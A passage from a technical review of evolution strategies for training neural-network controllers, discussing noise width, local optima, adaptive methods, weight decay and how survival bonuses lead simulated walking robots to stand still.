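The game's reward was also a problem because killing monsters could earn more than winning. PINSKY normally trains its networks with differential evolution, another evolutionary method, so it does not test ES directly. Its results do support the case for transfer. Networks seldom moved between very different kinds of level, but Dharna and colleagues found that these rare moves were crucial to the system's success.

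### When the task changes without a filter

Later studies have tested evolutionary methods on sequences of tasks that people chose in advance. *When Does Neuroevolution Outcompete Reinforcement Learning in Transfer Learning Tasks?* (Nisioti, Pedersen and colleagues, 2025) used levels of increasing difficulty, including a course with three obstacle heights. Evolutionary methods often did better than PPO, but their results varied by method, and many of their advantages disappeared when the robot's body became more complex. For ES, the study used CMA-ES, not OpenAI-ES.

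In *Continual Evolution Strategies in Control Tasks*, Pitzalis, Nisioti and colleagues (2026) trained one network with ES on a one-legged hopper, a swimmer and a two-legged walker in turn, for 1,000 updates each. ES learned every new task but lost much of its skill on the earlier ones. Mixing in episodes from old tasks preserved more of that skill, but with the largest share of old episodes, the network learned the later tasks less well.

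Here ES moved away from an old solution fairly easily. One reason may be that each robot had its own input layer, so the network had no established way of moving a new body.

*Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues, October 2026) reported cases in which ES did not leave. The paper compared ES, a genetic algorithm, PPO and several PPO variants in 18 settings, each a sequence of 20 tasks. The genetic algorithm keeps an archive of the best networks and mutates them, whereas ES moves a single centre. ES most often achieved the best balance between learning new tasks and retaining old ones, and it clearly led all the gradient-based methods in eight settings.

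The exceptions came when the experimenters repeatedly reversed the order of the available actions, so that an output that had meant "push left" now meant "push right". On two control problems, ES learned whichever order it solved first and never learned the other. These were Mountain Car, in which a weak engine has to rock a car up a hill, and Acrobot, in which a two-link pendulum has to swing above a set height. The genetic algorithm relearned the task after each reversal but forgot the previous order.

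On Mountain Car, every time step gives a reward of −1 until the car reaches the flag, so all policies that fail within the 500 steps return −500. If all 512 perturbed networks fail after a reversal, ES is on a plateau. On these problems, this version of ES subtracts the mean of the returns and divides by their spread instead of ranking them, so equal returns leave θ unchanged. The old network therefore works again when the original order is restored 200 updates later.

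Nisioti and colleagues give this explanation in their main text, saying that the returns hardly varied at the switch. However, their appendix reports that the variation rose at every switch for every population, including in these two settings. The method's hyperparameters favour the plateau explanation. If one network out of 512 succeeded while the rest tied, its standardised return would be about 22.6, and one update would move θ roughly a fifth of the way towards it. A search that does not move for 200 updates has therefore probably found very few such networks. This is an inference from the formula and does not resolve the contradiction in the paper.

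A change of task therefore frees ES only if some of the perturbed networks do better on the new task than others. POET's small mutations and minimum score make this likely, whereas reversing the actions can turn a good policy into one that fails completely. Nisioti and colleagues randomly perturbed trained networks and counted how many copies could solve both the current task and the next. Consistent with this account, methods with a larger share of such copies tended to balance learning and retention better, with a rank correlation of 0.77.

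They also built a two-dimensional test surface on which two tasks alternated every 100 updates. Each task had its own peaks, and the two shared a slightly higher one. The route to the shared peak passed through many small local optima separated by valleys. The genetic algorithm found the shared peak at every valley depth they tried, because it keeps any mutant that scores higher. Where the valleys were deep, ES with a noise width of σ = 0.2 stopped at a local optimum despite the alternation, while with σ = 0.4 it reached the shared peak and stayed. With σ = 0.8 it also reached the peak, but the task switches kept pulling it away, and only 4 of 24 runs ended there.

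## How the spread of the perturbations decides where the search settles

On the test surface of Nisioti and colleagues, ES handled deep valleys best at an intermediate noise width, σ. The width matters partly because it changes the objective that ES optimizes. A wider spread of perturbations averages the return over a larger region around the current parameters, so two searches on the same task can have different local optima if their σ differs.

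### Five landscapes with two parameters

Lehman and colleagues designed five surfaces to show how the spread of the perturbations affects where the search settles. Each surface assigns a score to every pair of parameters. They ran ES on these surfaces with perturbations drawn from a circular Gaussian of fixed width, and compared it with a finite-difference search, which follows the slope at a single point.

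| Landscape | Wide noise | Narrower noise | Finite differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donut: a round hill with a flat hole at the top that scores zero | σ = 0.16: the centre settles in the middle of the hole | σ = 0.04: keeps the cloud clear of the hole; σ = 0.002: settles on the rim | Settles on the rim |
| Narrowing Path: a ridge that rises to the right and gets thinner | σ = 0.12: stops early | Gets further as σ falls | Follows the whole path |
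| Fleeting Peaks: a rise to the right with small peaks on the way | σ = 0.16: passes all the small peaks | σ = 0.048: hops between peaks and sticks on the last; σ = 0.002: sticks on the first | Sticks on the first |
| Gradient Gap: a slope interrupted by a strip that scores zero | σ = 0.18: crosses the strip | Stops at the strip | Stops at the strip |
| Gradient Cliff: the same slope with nothing good beyond it | Stays on the near side | Stays on the near side | Stays on the near side |

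Wide noise lets the search cross the Gradient Gap because some samples land on the far side and score well, which pulls the centre across. On the Gradient Cliff, samples beyond the edge find no reward, so the centre does not move past it. Lehman and colleagues also gave the finite-difference search momentum, which carries each update further in the direction of earlier ones. With a momentum of at least 0.8, this search crossed the gap but also went over the cliff, because it had no information about the other side.

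In the Narrowing Path, by contrast, a wide spread of perturbations keeps ES from reaching the best scores. These lie at the far end of a ridge, where it is so thin that most of the perturbations would miss it. Their average score is higher further back, so ES stops there.

In the Donut landscape, the samples land on the high ring around the hole while the centre scores zero. Someone who trains a distribution of policies but then uses only the one at its centre can therefore see a good average return during training even though that policy fails.

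The frozen walker resembles the Narrowing Path more than the Gradient Gap, because many small changes to the weights leave it able to stand still but often ruin a well-timed jump. With wide noise, the search should therefore favour standing still over a fragile jump. Narrower noise would let the search keep such a jump, but it would be unlikely to find one from a standstill.

### A test on the simulated humanoid

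Lehman and colleagues tested whether the preference for robust regions also appears in a large network by training a humanoid to walk in three ways. They used ES with σ = 0.02, a genetic algorithm that kept the best 5 per cent of its networks and mutated them with much smaller noise (width 0.00224), and TRPO, a policy-gradient method that never perturbs the parameters at random. All three trained the same architecture, with about 167,000 parameters, until it scored roughly 6,000.

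The researchers took ten independently trained networks from each method. They measured each network's return over 1,000 episodes, then made 1,000 perturbed copies of it with σ = 0.02 and ran every copy for 100 episodes. The robustness score was the median return of the copies divided by the return of the original.

The ES networks were significantly more robust than those from the other two methods. The genetic algorithm's networks did worse than the ES networks even when the perturbations were no larger than the mutations used in training. The genetic algorithm needed small mutations because larger ones too rarely preserved a network's performance, which suggests that robust networks are uncommon in some parts of this search space.

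TRPO is the more informative comparison because it follows the slope of the return without parameter noise. If ES only followed that slope, its networks should be about as fragile as TRPO's. But the methods differ in other ways that could also affect robustness. For instance, a perturbation of fixed size is relatively smaller when the weights are large. Training ES at several noise widths and testing the resulting networks under the same perturbations would isolate the effect of σ.

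All the networks in the test walked, and the researchers chose them for having similar scores. The test therefore shows which of several good solutions ES tends to reach, but it doesn't directly measure whether ES gets stuck. The same tendency could lead ES to a poor solution.

### What averaging does to a peak

A Gaussian peak makes it possible to calculate how strong this preference is. Let the return be 1 at the top and fall off equally in all n directions:

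F(z) = exp(−‖z‖²/2s²)

where s is the width of the peak. Place the centre of the cloud exactly on the top. A sample is then z = σε, and its average return is

J(0) = E[exp(−σ²‖ε‖²/2s²)]

The squared length ‖ε‖² is a sum of n independent squares, so the average splits into n equal factors, one for each direction. Each factor is an ordinary Gaussian integral with the value √(s²/(s²+σ²)). Multiplying them gives

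J(0) = (s²/(s²+σ²))^(n/2)

This is the fraction of the peak's height that remains after averaging. The smoothed peak is still Gaussian, but its width grows from s to √(s²+σ²).

| Directions that matter (n) | Height left at σ = s/10 | Height left at σ = s/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | less than 10⁻⁴⁸ |

Averaging over noise half as wide as a peak lowers the peak by a fifth in two dimensions and by practically its whole height in a hundred. The loss grows because small deviations in each dimension add up, so a typical sample lies about σ√n from the centre, where σ is the width of the noise and n is the number of dimensions. With n = 100 and σ = s/2, where s is the width of the peak, that distance is five peak widths.

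A low, broad peak can therefore have a higher average than a tall, narrow one. For example, with n = 100, one peak might have height 300 and width 1, and another height 100 and width 5. With σ = 0.1, the averages at their tops are about 182 and 98. With σ = 0.2, they are about 42 and 92, so the broad peak now has the higher average.

ES won't always move from the tall peak to the broad one. If the peaks are far apart, both remain local optima of J, and the starting point determines which one the search climbs. But averaging can flatten a narrow peak on the side of a broad hill so much that the search no longer stops there, which is how wide noise gets past the small peaks in Fleeting Peaks. Averaging can also remove a narrow peak that was worth finding.

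The formula also limits what the Gradient Gap implies for large networks. Two equal peaks of width 1, placed 4 apart, merge into a single smoothed peak once σ reaches √3, or about 1.7. Smoothing with this σ leaves each peak with a quarter of its height in two dimensions, but only about 10⁻³⁰ of it in a hundred. Noise wide enough to remove the valley between the peaks therefore also flattens the peaks almost completely in high dimensions.

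These figures assume that every direction matters equally. If the return depends on only k directions, the others contribute factors of 1, and k replaces n in the formula. At σ = s/2, a peak keeps at least half its height if at most 6 directions matter, and at least a tenth if at most 20 do. At σ = s/10, it keeps at least half with up to 139 directions.

Neural networks probably have many flat directions. Wierstra and colleagues describe training network weights as a problem with highly redundant optima, in which many different settings produce the best behaviour. This redundancy makes the effective number of dimensions smaller than the number of parameters, but it is not enough to determine how much smaller.

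If returns have no random variation, ranking the samples keeps the update pointing to the top of a single smooth peak even after the average height has become negligible. Samples closer to the top always rank higher, however small the differences in return. If the same policy can score differently from one episode to the next, noise hides those small differences and ranking can't recover them.

### Whether ES is finite differences after all

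Raisbeck, Allen and colleagues (2019) argue in *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* that the distinction Lehman and colleagues drew between evolution strategies and finite differences fades in large networks. They prove that the two methods' gradient estimates converge as the number of parameters grows.

Their finite-difference method uses the same Gaussian perturbations as ES. It takes the change in return, F(z) − F(θ), multiplies it by the perturbation and divides by the squared length of the perturbation. ES omits both the subtraction and the division. In high dimensions neither omission matters much:

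1. The lengths of the perturbations are nearly equal. Their average approaches σ√n, while their standard deviation approaches only about 0.7σ. Dividing by the squared length therefore amounts to multiplying every term by the same constant, which only rescales the step.
2. Subtracting F(θ) changes the sum by F(θ) times the total of all the perturbations. That total averages out as the number of samples grows. With mirrored sampling it is exactly zero, because every perturbation has its opposite.

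The proof does not require σ to be small, but a small σ helps the estimate that the two methods share match the true slope at θ. They match if the return is nearly linear over the distance that the perturbations cover. That distance is σ√n rather than σ, so even the humanoid's σ of 0.02 puts its perturbed networks about 8 units from θ.

The two papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest, because Lehman and colleagues compared ES with finite differences that use tiny steps, whereas Raisbeck and colleagues gave both methods steps of the same size. A finite-difference search with large steps also averages over its surroundings, so it would tend to settle in broad regions, as ES does.

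Researchers disagree about why ES works. Raisbeck and colleagues think it probably succeeds by following the ordinary gradient, with σ too small for averaging to matter. They also note that in many dimensions the perturbed samples lie close to a hollow sphere, with almost none near the centre, which two-dimensional pictures can't show. The robustness of the humanoids is evidence that averaging has an effect at σ = 0.02, but it doesn't show how much averaging contributes to learning to walk.

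### Where local optima do not exist

In one class of problems, a search over policies never has to move to a worse policy. *Agent Spaces* (Raisbeck, Allen and Lee, 2021) discusses this class in connection with the policy improvement theorem, a classical result about decision processes. The theorem applies if there are finitely many states and actions, rewards are bounded, and later rewards are discounted. The next state must also depend only on the current state and action, and the policy must be free to choose its action in each state independently.

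Under those conditions, any policy that is not optimal can be improved by changing what it does in a single state. The new policy does at least as well from every state and strictly better from at least one. A series of such changes leads to an optimal policy without lowering the return.

Plateaus are still possible. For example, a simplified walker might have only two states, at the edge of a gap and in the air. At the edge, it can stay, for a return of 0, or jump. In the air, it can tuck its legs and fall, for a return of −100, or stretch them out and land, for a return of +200. Its current policy is to stay when it is at the edge and to tuck its legs if it is ever in the air.

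Changing only the first choice lowers the return to −100. Changing only the second, the landing, is an improvement in the theorem's sense because the policy now does better from mid-air, but an episode that starts at the edge still returns 0 because the walker never leaves the ground. Changing the first choice after that raises the return to 200. A method that estimates the value of each state separately can detect the improvement in landing, provided it has tried landing. ES cannot detect it because it uses only the return of the whole episode.

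The walkers in the gap experiments also fail the theorem's conditions. Their positions and speeds are continuous, and their sensors do not measure the full state. A network's weights affect the walker's actions in many situations, so the search can't freely change how the walker lands without also changing how it stands. Even finite problems can be too large for the theorem to help in practice, because the number of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of states.

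Raisbeck, Allen and Lee note that outside this class, the starting point and sampling distance determine where a search ends if it moves gradually and looks only for higher returns nearby. Changing how the search samples is therefore an obvious remedy to try.

### Letting the search shape its own noise

OpenAI-ES samples perturbations with the same spread in every direction and keeps that spread fixed. Three older methods use the samples to adapt the width of the distribution and, to varying degrees, its shape.

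sNES, or separable natural evolution strategies, keeps one width for each parameter. Write a sample's deviation in parameter i as sᵢ, measured in units of the current width, and give each sample a weight u according to its rank, with the weights adding up to zero. The update is

σᵢ ← σᵢ · exp((η/2) Σ u (sᵢ² − 1))

where η is a learning rate and the sum runs over the samples. If the good samples tend to lie more than one width from the centre, σᵢ grows. If they lie closer in, it shrinks.

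xNES, exponential natural evolution strategies, extends this to pairs of parameters. When good samples tend to raise two parameters together, the cloud stretches along that diagonal. The method updates the overall size of the cloud and its shape separately. It applies both updates through an exponential, which guarantees that no width can become negative.

CMA-ES uses a similar rule for the shape but moves its centre towards a weighted average of only the better half of the samples. It also keeps a record of the centre's recent moves. It takes larger steps when successive moves point the same way and smaller ones when the moves cancel out. Wierstra and colleagues show that, without this record, its updates are nearly the same as those of xNES.

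Learning the full shape of the perturbation cloud helps when a valley runs diagonally to the parameter axes. On a stretched test surface of this kind in two dimensions, sNES needed about 10,000 times as many evaluations as xNES, which learns the full shape. In higher dimensions, sNES failed. But describing the full shape in d dimensions takes d(d+1)/2 numbers, which would be almost 14 billion for the humanoid network.

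None of these rules is designed to escape a local optimum. For the Gaussian peak above, differentiating J with respect to σ shows that widening the cloud raises the average only if the cloud's centre is more than √(n(s²+σ²)) from the top. With n = 100 and s = 1, that is at least 10 peak widths. Anywhere closer, shrinking the cloud raises the average. An adaptive search that has climbed a poor peak can therefore improve its average return by reducing its noise, and each reduction makes escape less likely. Lehman and colleagues similarly note that a search that controls its own noise can appear robust by making its perturbations trivial. OpenAI-ES can't do this because its σ is fixed.

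Wierstra and colleagues observed this contraction on a surface made of many small basins of random depth. Replacing the Gaussian with a Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces very long jumps, made the search perform two to three times better. On another surface, where the overall slope leads away from the best valley, the Cauchy version was much less sensitive to the initial noise width.

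Both tests used a hill-climber, which moves straight to any sample that beats the current best. An ES that averages its samples benefits less from a lucky long jump, because the average usually stays in the old basin. Simply giving OpenAI-ES heavy-tailed noise may therefore achieve little.

### Growing weights

*Efficacy of Modern Neuro-Evolutionary Strategies for Continuous Control Optimization* (Pagliuca, Milano and Nolfi, 2019) compared these adaptive methods with OpenAI-ES on simulated robots and two other control problems. OpenAI-ES did significantly better on five of the seven tasks and about as well on the other two. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane, OpenAI-ES averaged 6,557, while the three adaptive methods scored between 2,602 and 3,006.

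The trained networks also differed greatly in weight size. On HalfCheetah the average weight was 0.19 for OpenAI-ES, 4.3 for CMA-ES, 11.1 for sNES and 13.5 for xNES. Large weights can stall a search because the hidden units in these networks only output values between −1 and 1. When large weights push a unit close to either limit, small changes to the weights hardly alter its output. The perturbed policies then behave alike, which leaves the search on a near-plateau.

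The OpenAI-ES weights stayed small even on the two tasks where Pagliuca and colleagues used no weight decay. The researchers attribute this to Adam, the rule OpenAI-ES uses to turn gradient estimates into steps. Weight decay was still essential on harder tasks. In a separate set of simulated robots, removing it lowered the average score of a four-legged robot from 1,422 to 46 and that of a humanoid from 1,867 to 182, but made no significant difference to the other three.

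### Adding mirrored sampling and weight decay to other methods

If OpenAI-ES owes its advantage to such techniques, adding them to the adaptive methods should help. Pagliuca (2026), in *Enhancing Performance of Evolutionary Strategies with Symmetric Sampling (Furthermore, Weight Decay)*, tried this with CMA-ES, sNES and xNES, running each method plain, with mirrored (also called symmetric) sampling, with weight decay, and with both.

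Two of the four tasks were HalfCheetah and Hopper, a one-legged robot, both rewarded mainly for forward progress. The other two used a swarm of ten wheeled robots. In one, the robots had to gather close together or in a nest, and in the other they had to collect food and carry it to the nest. The networks had between 406 and 1,656 parameters. The table gives average scores over ten runs, including those of a simple hill-climber that Pagliuca added for comparison.

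| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Swarm gathering | Swarm foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES, plain | 325 | 1,428 | 0.90 | 154 |
| with mirrored sampling | 1,192 | 1,533 | 1.15 | 179 |
| with weight decay | 687 | 1,450 | 1.13 | 169 |
| with both | 1,319 | 1,863 | 1.04 | 160 |
| sNES, plain | 296 | 827 | 0.73 | 86 |
| with mirrored sampling | 1,328 | 1,158 | 0.79 | 95 |
| with weight decay | 262 | 1,395 | 0.82 | 123 |
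| with both | 637 | 1,314 | 0.95 | 130 |
| xNES, plain | 351 | 1,619 | 0.70 | 158 |
| with mirrored sampling | 1,561 | 1,793 | 0.81 | 161 |
| with weight decay | 470 | 1,453 | 0.83 | 156 |
| with both | 782 | 1,340 | 0.93 | 151 |
| Hill-climber | 67 | 302 | 1.40 | 176 |

Mirrored sampling raised the average in all twelve comparisons with the plain methods. The gains were statistically significant for all three methods on HalfCheetah but for none on Hopper. In the swarm tasks, only CMA-ES improved significantly from mirrored sampling alone.

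Part of the gain from mirrored sampling may come from larger samples. In the pseudocode, mirrored sampling draws as many perturbations as the plain method and also tests their opposites, so each update on HalfCheetah uses 52 networks instead of 26. With the same total number of evaluations, the search makes half as many updates, each based on better information. A plain method with 52 independent perturbations would have been a useful control.

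Weight decay was less reliable. On its own, it lowered the average of sNES on HalfCheetah and of xNES on Hopper and foraging, though only slightly on foraging. Adding it to mirrored sampling lowered the average in six of the twelve cases. The largest drops were on HalfCheetah, where sNES fell from 1,328 to 637 and xNES from 1,561 to 782.

One possible reason is the way the pseudocode applies weight decay. In CMA-ES, Pagliuca multiplied the decay by the current step size, so it weakens as the search narrows. In sNES and xNES, the decay shrinks the parameters by 0.5 per cent at every update, regardless of the noise width. Late in a run, when the search takes small steps, that shrinkage could pull the centre away from a good solution. CMA-ES was the only method whose average rose on all four tasks with weight decay alone, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

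Smaller weights also do not explain all of the improvement. On HalfCheetah, the average weight of xNES was 26.7 in the plain version, 7.7 with mirrored sampling, 3.7 with weight decay and 2.0 with both. Mirrored sampling alone scored best, even though both versions with weight decay had smaller weights. Across all methods, larger weights were correlated with lower scores on three of the four tasks, with rank correlations between −0.31 and −0.35. On Hopper, the correlation was close to zero across all methods and 0.53 for xNES alone.

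The hill-climber was by far the worst method on the two walking robots. But on swarm gathering it beat every version of the three adaptive methods, and on foraging only CMA-ES with mirrored sampling had a higher average. Learning the shape of the noise therefore does not reliably prevent poor results.

Pagliuca describes the plain methods as stuck in suboptimal solutions, and their ten runs on HalfCheetah did end at similar, low scores. But the scores alone don't show whether the runs reached a local optimum or a plateau caused by large weights. This matters because smaller weights could restore the signal on such a plateau but would not remove a local optimum created by the reward.

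### Starting again, or changing the width during a run

Restarting abandons the current position. Wierstra and colleagues tested their scheme of dividing the available time among successive runs on mathematical surfaces with many peaks. On one surface, where most single runs got caught in local optima, the scheme reliably found the best solution within 300,000 evaluations when the first run received a tenth of the time. However, a search that would have succeeded on its first run took ten times as long.

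In five dimensions, xNES with restarts clearly outperformed a version of CMA-ES on ten of twelve such surfaces. The methods did about equally well on the other two, one with 21 separate peaks and the other with 101, both without an overall pattern. The tests did not include policies learned from rewards.

According to their analysis, restarts can also work if a single run has any chance of succeeding within some finite time. The chance that at least one run succeeds then approaches certainty as the total time grows, but this can be slow. Even if the frozen walkers had an 11 per cent chance of escape per run, about the highest rate consistent with their 25 failures, reaching a 95 per cent chance of success would take 26 full runs. If every start leads to the same frozen posture, no number of restarts will help.

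Narrowing the noise during a run is a milder intervention. The schedule Wang and colleagues used cut the distance between their perturbed walkers and the centre from about 5.3 units to about 0.5. They used the same schedule in every run, so their results do not show whether it helped.

Judging by the five landscapes, reducing σ, the spread of the perturbations, during the search would help on some surfaces and hurt on others. On Fleeting Peaks, wide noise could carry the search past the small peaks before narrower noise settled it on the highest one. On the Narrowing Path, reducing σ would let a stalled search move further along. But on the Donut, wide noise brings the centre of the search into the middle of the hole. If σ then shrinks quickly enough for all the samples to fit inside the hole, they all score zero and the search has no slope to follow out.

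## Robots that stand still to collect a bonus for staying upright

The walkers at the edge of a gap stopped because they would have lost points by falling. In many standard walking tasks, a robot can also earn points just by not falling. In these tasks, ES often produces a robot that holds a stable posture until the episode ends.

### What the bonus is for

A survival bonus is a fixed reward for every time step in which the robot has not fallen. It is a form of reward shaping, which supplements the reward for a task with rewards for abilities that help with it. A robot has to stay upright to walk, so rewarding it for staying upright should make walking easier to learn.

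Farama Foundation's *Walker2D*, the reference page for a two-legged robot in the MuJoCo physics simulator, gives a typical reward formula. At each step, the robot earns 1 point if its torso is within set limits of height and tilt, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a very small penalty for using its motors. A step lasts 0.008 seconds, so each metre forward is worth 125 points. An episode ends when the robot falls or after 1,000 steps, so standing still for a full episode earns about 1,000 points.

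MuJoCo's humanoid earns 5 points per step for staying upright. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) point out that it can therefore collect almost 5,000 points by standing still, and slightly more if it falls forward at the end. Earlier studies measured how quickly a method reached 2,500 or 5,280 points on this task. Mania and colleagues considered such thresholds meaningless as a test of walking and used 6,000 instead.

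### When standing still is only a local optimum

The following example compares four hypothetical policies under the Walker2D reward, without the penalty for motor use and with different bonuses. The three that move travel at 1 metre per second, which earns them 1 point per step on top of the bonus.

| Policy | No bonus | Bonus of 1 | Bonus of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still for 1,000 steps | 0 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
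| Lunges forward and falls after 50 steps | 50 | 100 | 300 |
| Walks with a 0.1 per cent risk of falling at each step | 632 | 1,265 | 3,794 |
| Walks for 1,000 steps without falling | 1,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |

A small change to a network that stands still is more likely to produce a lunge than a steady walk. Without a bonus, the lunge earns 50 points more than standing, so ES can adopt it and gradually turn it into steps. With a bonus of 1 per step, the lunge scores 900 points less than standing because the robot loses the bonus for the other 950 steps. Standing still is then a local optimum. Both walkers would earn more, but ES is unlikely to sample either.

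Lowering the bonus from 5 to 1 does not help a search that ranks its returns, because the lunge still ranks below standing. With a bonus of b, the lunge ranks higher only if 50(b + 1) > 1,000b, so b must be below about 0.053.

With a bonus of 5, whether standing still is the true optimum depends on how safely the robot can walk. If it can learn to walk without falling, standing still is only a local optimum. But if every walk it could learn carries the 0.1 per cent risk, standing still earns 5,000 points and walking earns 3,794, so ES has found the best policy for the reward as written.

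More generally, walking earns more than standing if

N(b + u − c) > Tb

where T is the length of a full episode, N the average number of steps before the walker falls or the episode ends, u the reward for speed per step, and c the cost of moving. For a robot that never falls, N equals T and the bonus cancels out. Walking is then better whenever u exceeds c. If moving costs more than it earns, standing still is better even without a bonus.

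### Higher scores than PPO, but less walking

Pagliuca and colleagues tested OpenAI-ES and PPO on five robots in PyBullet, a free alternative to MuJoCo. PyBullet's designers had written its rewards for reinforcement learning, with six terms:

| Term | Weight for four robots | Weight for the humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Speed towards the target | 1 | 1 |
| Bonus for each step upright | 1 | 2 |
| Electricity (motor command times joint speed) | −2 | −8.5 |
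| Motor effort (squared motor command) | −0.1 | −0.425 |
| Each joint at its limit | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Falling | −1 | −1 |

Over ten runs per robot, ES earned higher returns than PPO on the one-legged Hopper, HalfCheetah, the two-legged Walker2D and the four-legged Ant. But the robots trained with PPO were much better at walking towards the target. In most ES runs on these four, the robot settled into a posture it could hold without moving. The humanoid moved on the spot to delay falling as long as possible, and on this robot PPO earned the higher return.

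Since standing still outscored PPO's walking, PPO's results don't show that ES missed a better policy under this reward. A better test would be to use the original reward to score robots that ES had trained without the bonus. In a later experiment, apparently with speed as the only reward, ES-trained Hoppers averaged 2,293 points, or about 2.3 points per step over a full episode. If their motor and joint penalties totaled less than 2.3 points per step, they would outscore a motionless robot under the original reward, and standing still would be a local optimum. Pagliuca and colleagues do not report this comparison.

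A survival bonus does not always stop ES from learning to walk. In the same study, OpenAI-ES averaged 5,087 points on MuJoCo's Walker2D, whose reward also includes a bonus, while standing still earns about 1,000. One likely reason it learned to walk is that Walker2D penalizes movement very little. The penalty for running all six motors at full power is at most 0.006 points per step, whereas PyBullet penalizes electricity use heavily. The MuJoCo humanoid's average of 5,661 is harder to interpret, because with a bonus of 5 per step most of that score could come from staying upright.

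### A different reward for each robot

Pagliuca and colleagues then rewrote the rewards to suit ES. Rewarding speed alone was enough for Hopper and Walker2D. It also worked in most HalfCheetah runs, but in some the robot did not use all its joints properly. Restoring the penalty of 0.1 for each joint at its limit fixed this.

With these two terms, some of the Ants slid forward and fell, while others stood still even though they received no bonus for it. The researchers added a bonus of 0.01 per step and an equally small penalty for motor effort, and all the runs then did fairly well. With a bonus that small, a lunge in the example above would rank higher than standing still.

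The humanoid exploited a flaw in the simulator. It pushed its joints past their limits for several steps and then reversed its motors, so that the simulator's correcting force added to the motors' force and threw it forward. To stop this, the researchers added a penalty for forcing the joints past their limits. They also raised the bonus to 0.75 and added a small penalty for facing away from the target. With all six terms, most runs produced a good walk. The humanoid averaged 1,867 points with 500 perturbed networks per update, but scored below 200 with 40, 100 or 200 networks.

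PPO did much worse with the rewritten rewards on every robot except the humanoid. Hopper and Walker2D never improved, while HalfCheetah and Ant improved at first and then declined. The humanoid may have been the exception because its new reward still included a large bonus.

### The same robots with and without the bonus

Milano and Nolfi (2022), in *Qualitative differences between evolutionary strategies and reinforcement learning methods*, examined the bonus more directly by training PyBullet's Hopper and Walker2D with and without it. They used OpenAI-ES, PPO and two other reinforcement-learning methods, TD3 and SAC. TD3 trains a deterministic policy using the lower of two networks' estimates of future reward. SAC trains a policy that chooses its actions partly at random, and rewards it for keeping them varied.

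The researchers ran each combination ten times. They tested the best robot from each run over five episodes and measured how far it travelled, which a survival bonus cannot inflate.

| Method | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI-ES | Learned to walk | Stood still |
| PPO | Fell after a few steps | Did better |
| TD3 | Failed on Walker2D and in some Hopper runs | Did better |
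| SAC | Learned to walk in most runs | Similar average, with less variation between runs |

The bonus therefore had opposite effects on ES and PPO. Milano and Nolfi infer that it helped the SAC runs that would otherwise have failed and held back the others. An average alone would not show this difference between runs.

### Whether noisy actions explain the difference

Both studies suggest that the difference comes from noise in the actions. PPO adds a lot of noise early in training, which keeps knocking the robot off balance. The robot can't just hold a posture, and it has to learn to stay upright before it can walk. A survival bonus helps because lasting even a few more steps earns more reward. With ES, the robot's actions are almost deterministic, so it can learn to walk directly, but it can also find a posture that earns the whole bonus without any further skill.

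The results for the other two methods do not fit this explanation well. TD3 trains a deterministic policy, so it should behave like ES, but it benefited from the bonus. This is a weak counterexample, because TD3 normally adds noise to its actions while gathering experience. SAC's policy is noisy, so it should need the bonus as PPO does, but it usually learned to walk without it. Milano and Nolfi conclude that the methods must also differ in how well they explore, and note that SAC's reward for varied actions improves its exploration.

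They also tried adding noise to the actions in ES. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 improved results on Hopper and the humanoid and made no significant difference on Walker2D. Noise like PPO's, with a standard deviation that started near 1, made results significantly worse on all three. This supports the view that strong noise makes walking harder to learn, but it doesn't show whether strong noise would stop ES from settling on a motionless posture. The smaller amount evidently doesn't prevent this, since Pagliuca and colleagues had used it in the runs that ended with robots standing still.

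Discounting may also play a part, though neither study tested it. Reinforcement-learning methods usually give later rewards less weight, often reducing it by 1 per cent per step. With that discount and a bonus of 1, standing still is worth about 100 points instead of 1,000, and the 50-step lunge about 79 instead of 100. The lunge is still worse, but by much less. ES doesn't discount rewards, so a fall loses all the remaining bonus at full value. This could help explain why none of the other three methods settled on standing still, but not why PPO fell over without the bonus.

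The methods also used different networks. According to Milano and Nolfi, the ES policies had 64 hidden units, while PPO's had two layers of 256 on these robots. Comparing the two rewards within a single method avoids this problem, so it gives stronger evidence than comparing the methods.

### Bipedal Walker probably has no survival bonus

Milano and Nolfi ran the same comparison on the Hardcore version of Bipedal Walker, the environment where the POET walkers froze. With all four methods, the robots learned to walk without the bonus and travelled less far with it. The paper describes a bonus for staying upright as part of the standard reward, but the environment's documentation does not.

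Gymnasium lists no survival bonus for BipedalWalker on either the normal or the Hardcore course, and its version history, from v0 to v3, does not mention one. Neither does *BipedalWalker v2*, a page on an older version. In Wang and colleagues' formula, the tilt penalty depends only on changes in the hull's angle, so a robot can't accumulate points by staying upright.

Milano and Nolfi may have used a modified copy of the environment, or may have meant the penalty for tilting or for falling. If they removed a penalty, their result is evidence about penalties rather than bonuses. The Hopper and Walker2D results do not have this problem, because PyBullet's standard reward does include a bonus.

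### Removing the bonus during training

Mania and colleagues encountered the same behaviour with Augmented Random Search (ARS), a simplified relative of OpenAI-ES. ARS also tests random perturbations in mirrored pairs, but it uses their returns instead of the ranks of those returns. It divides each update by the standard deviation of the returns, puts the robot's observations on a common scale, and can discard the perturbations that did worst. The policies have no hidden layers, so each motor command is a weighted sum of the observations.

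With the standard MuJoCo rewards, ARS produced robots that stood still for 1,000 steps. Mania and colleagues call these policies likely local optima. They think the bonus for staying upright steers ARS away from movements that lead to an early fall, which it has to try to discover walking. They suspect that designers added the bonus to help policies with noisy actions, which can't stand still anyway.

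To fix this, they subtracted the bonus during training and used the standard reward, including the bonus, only to test the finished policies. The best humanoid policies then averaged more than 11,500 points, compared with at most about 5,000 for standing still. Better policies of the same kind therefore existed under the standard reward, but the search that produced the motionless humanoid had failed to find them.

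Removing the bonus did not eliminate every local optimum. In a test with 100 random seeds, ARS succeeded about 70 per cent of the time on most of the robots but only 20 per cent on Walker2D. Some humanoids hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirling motion.

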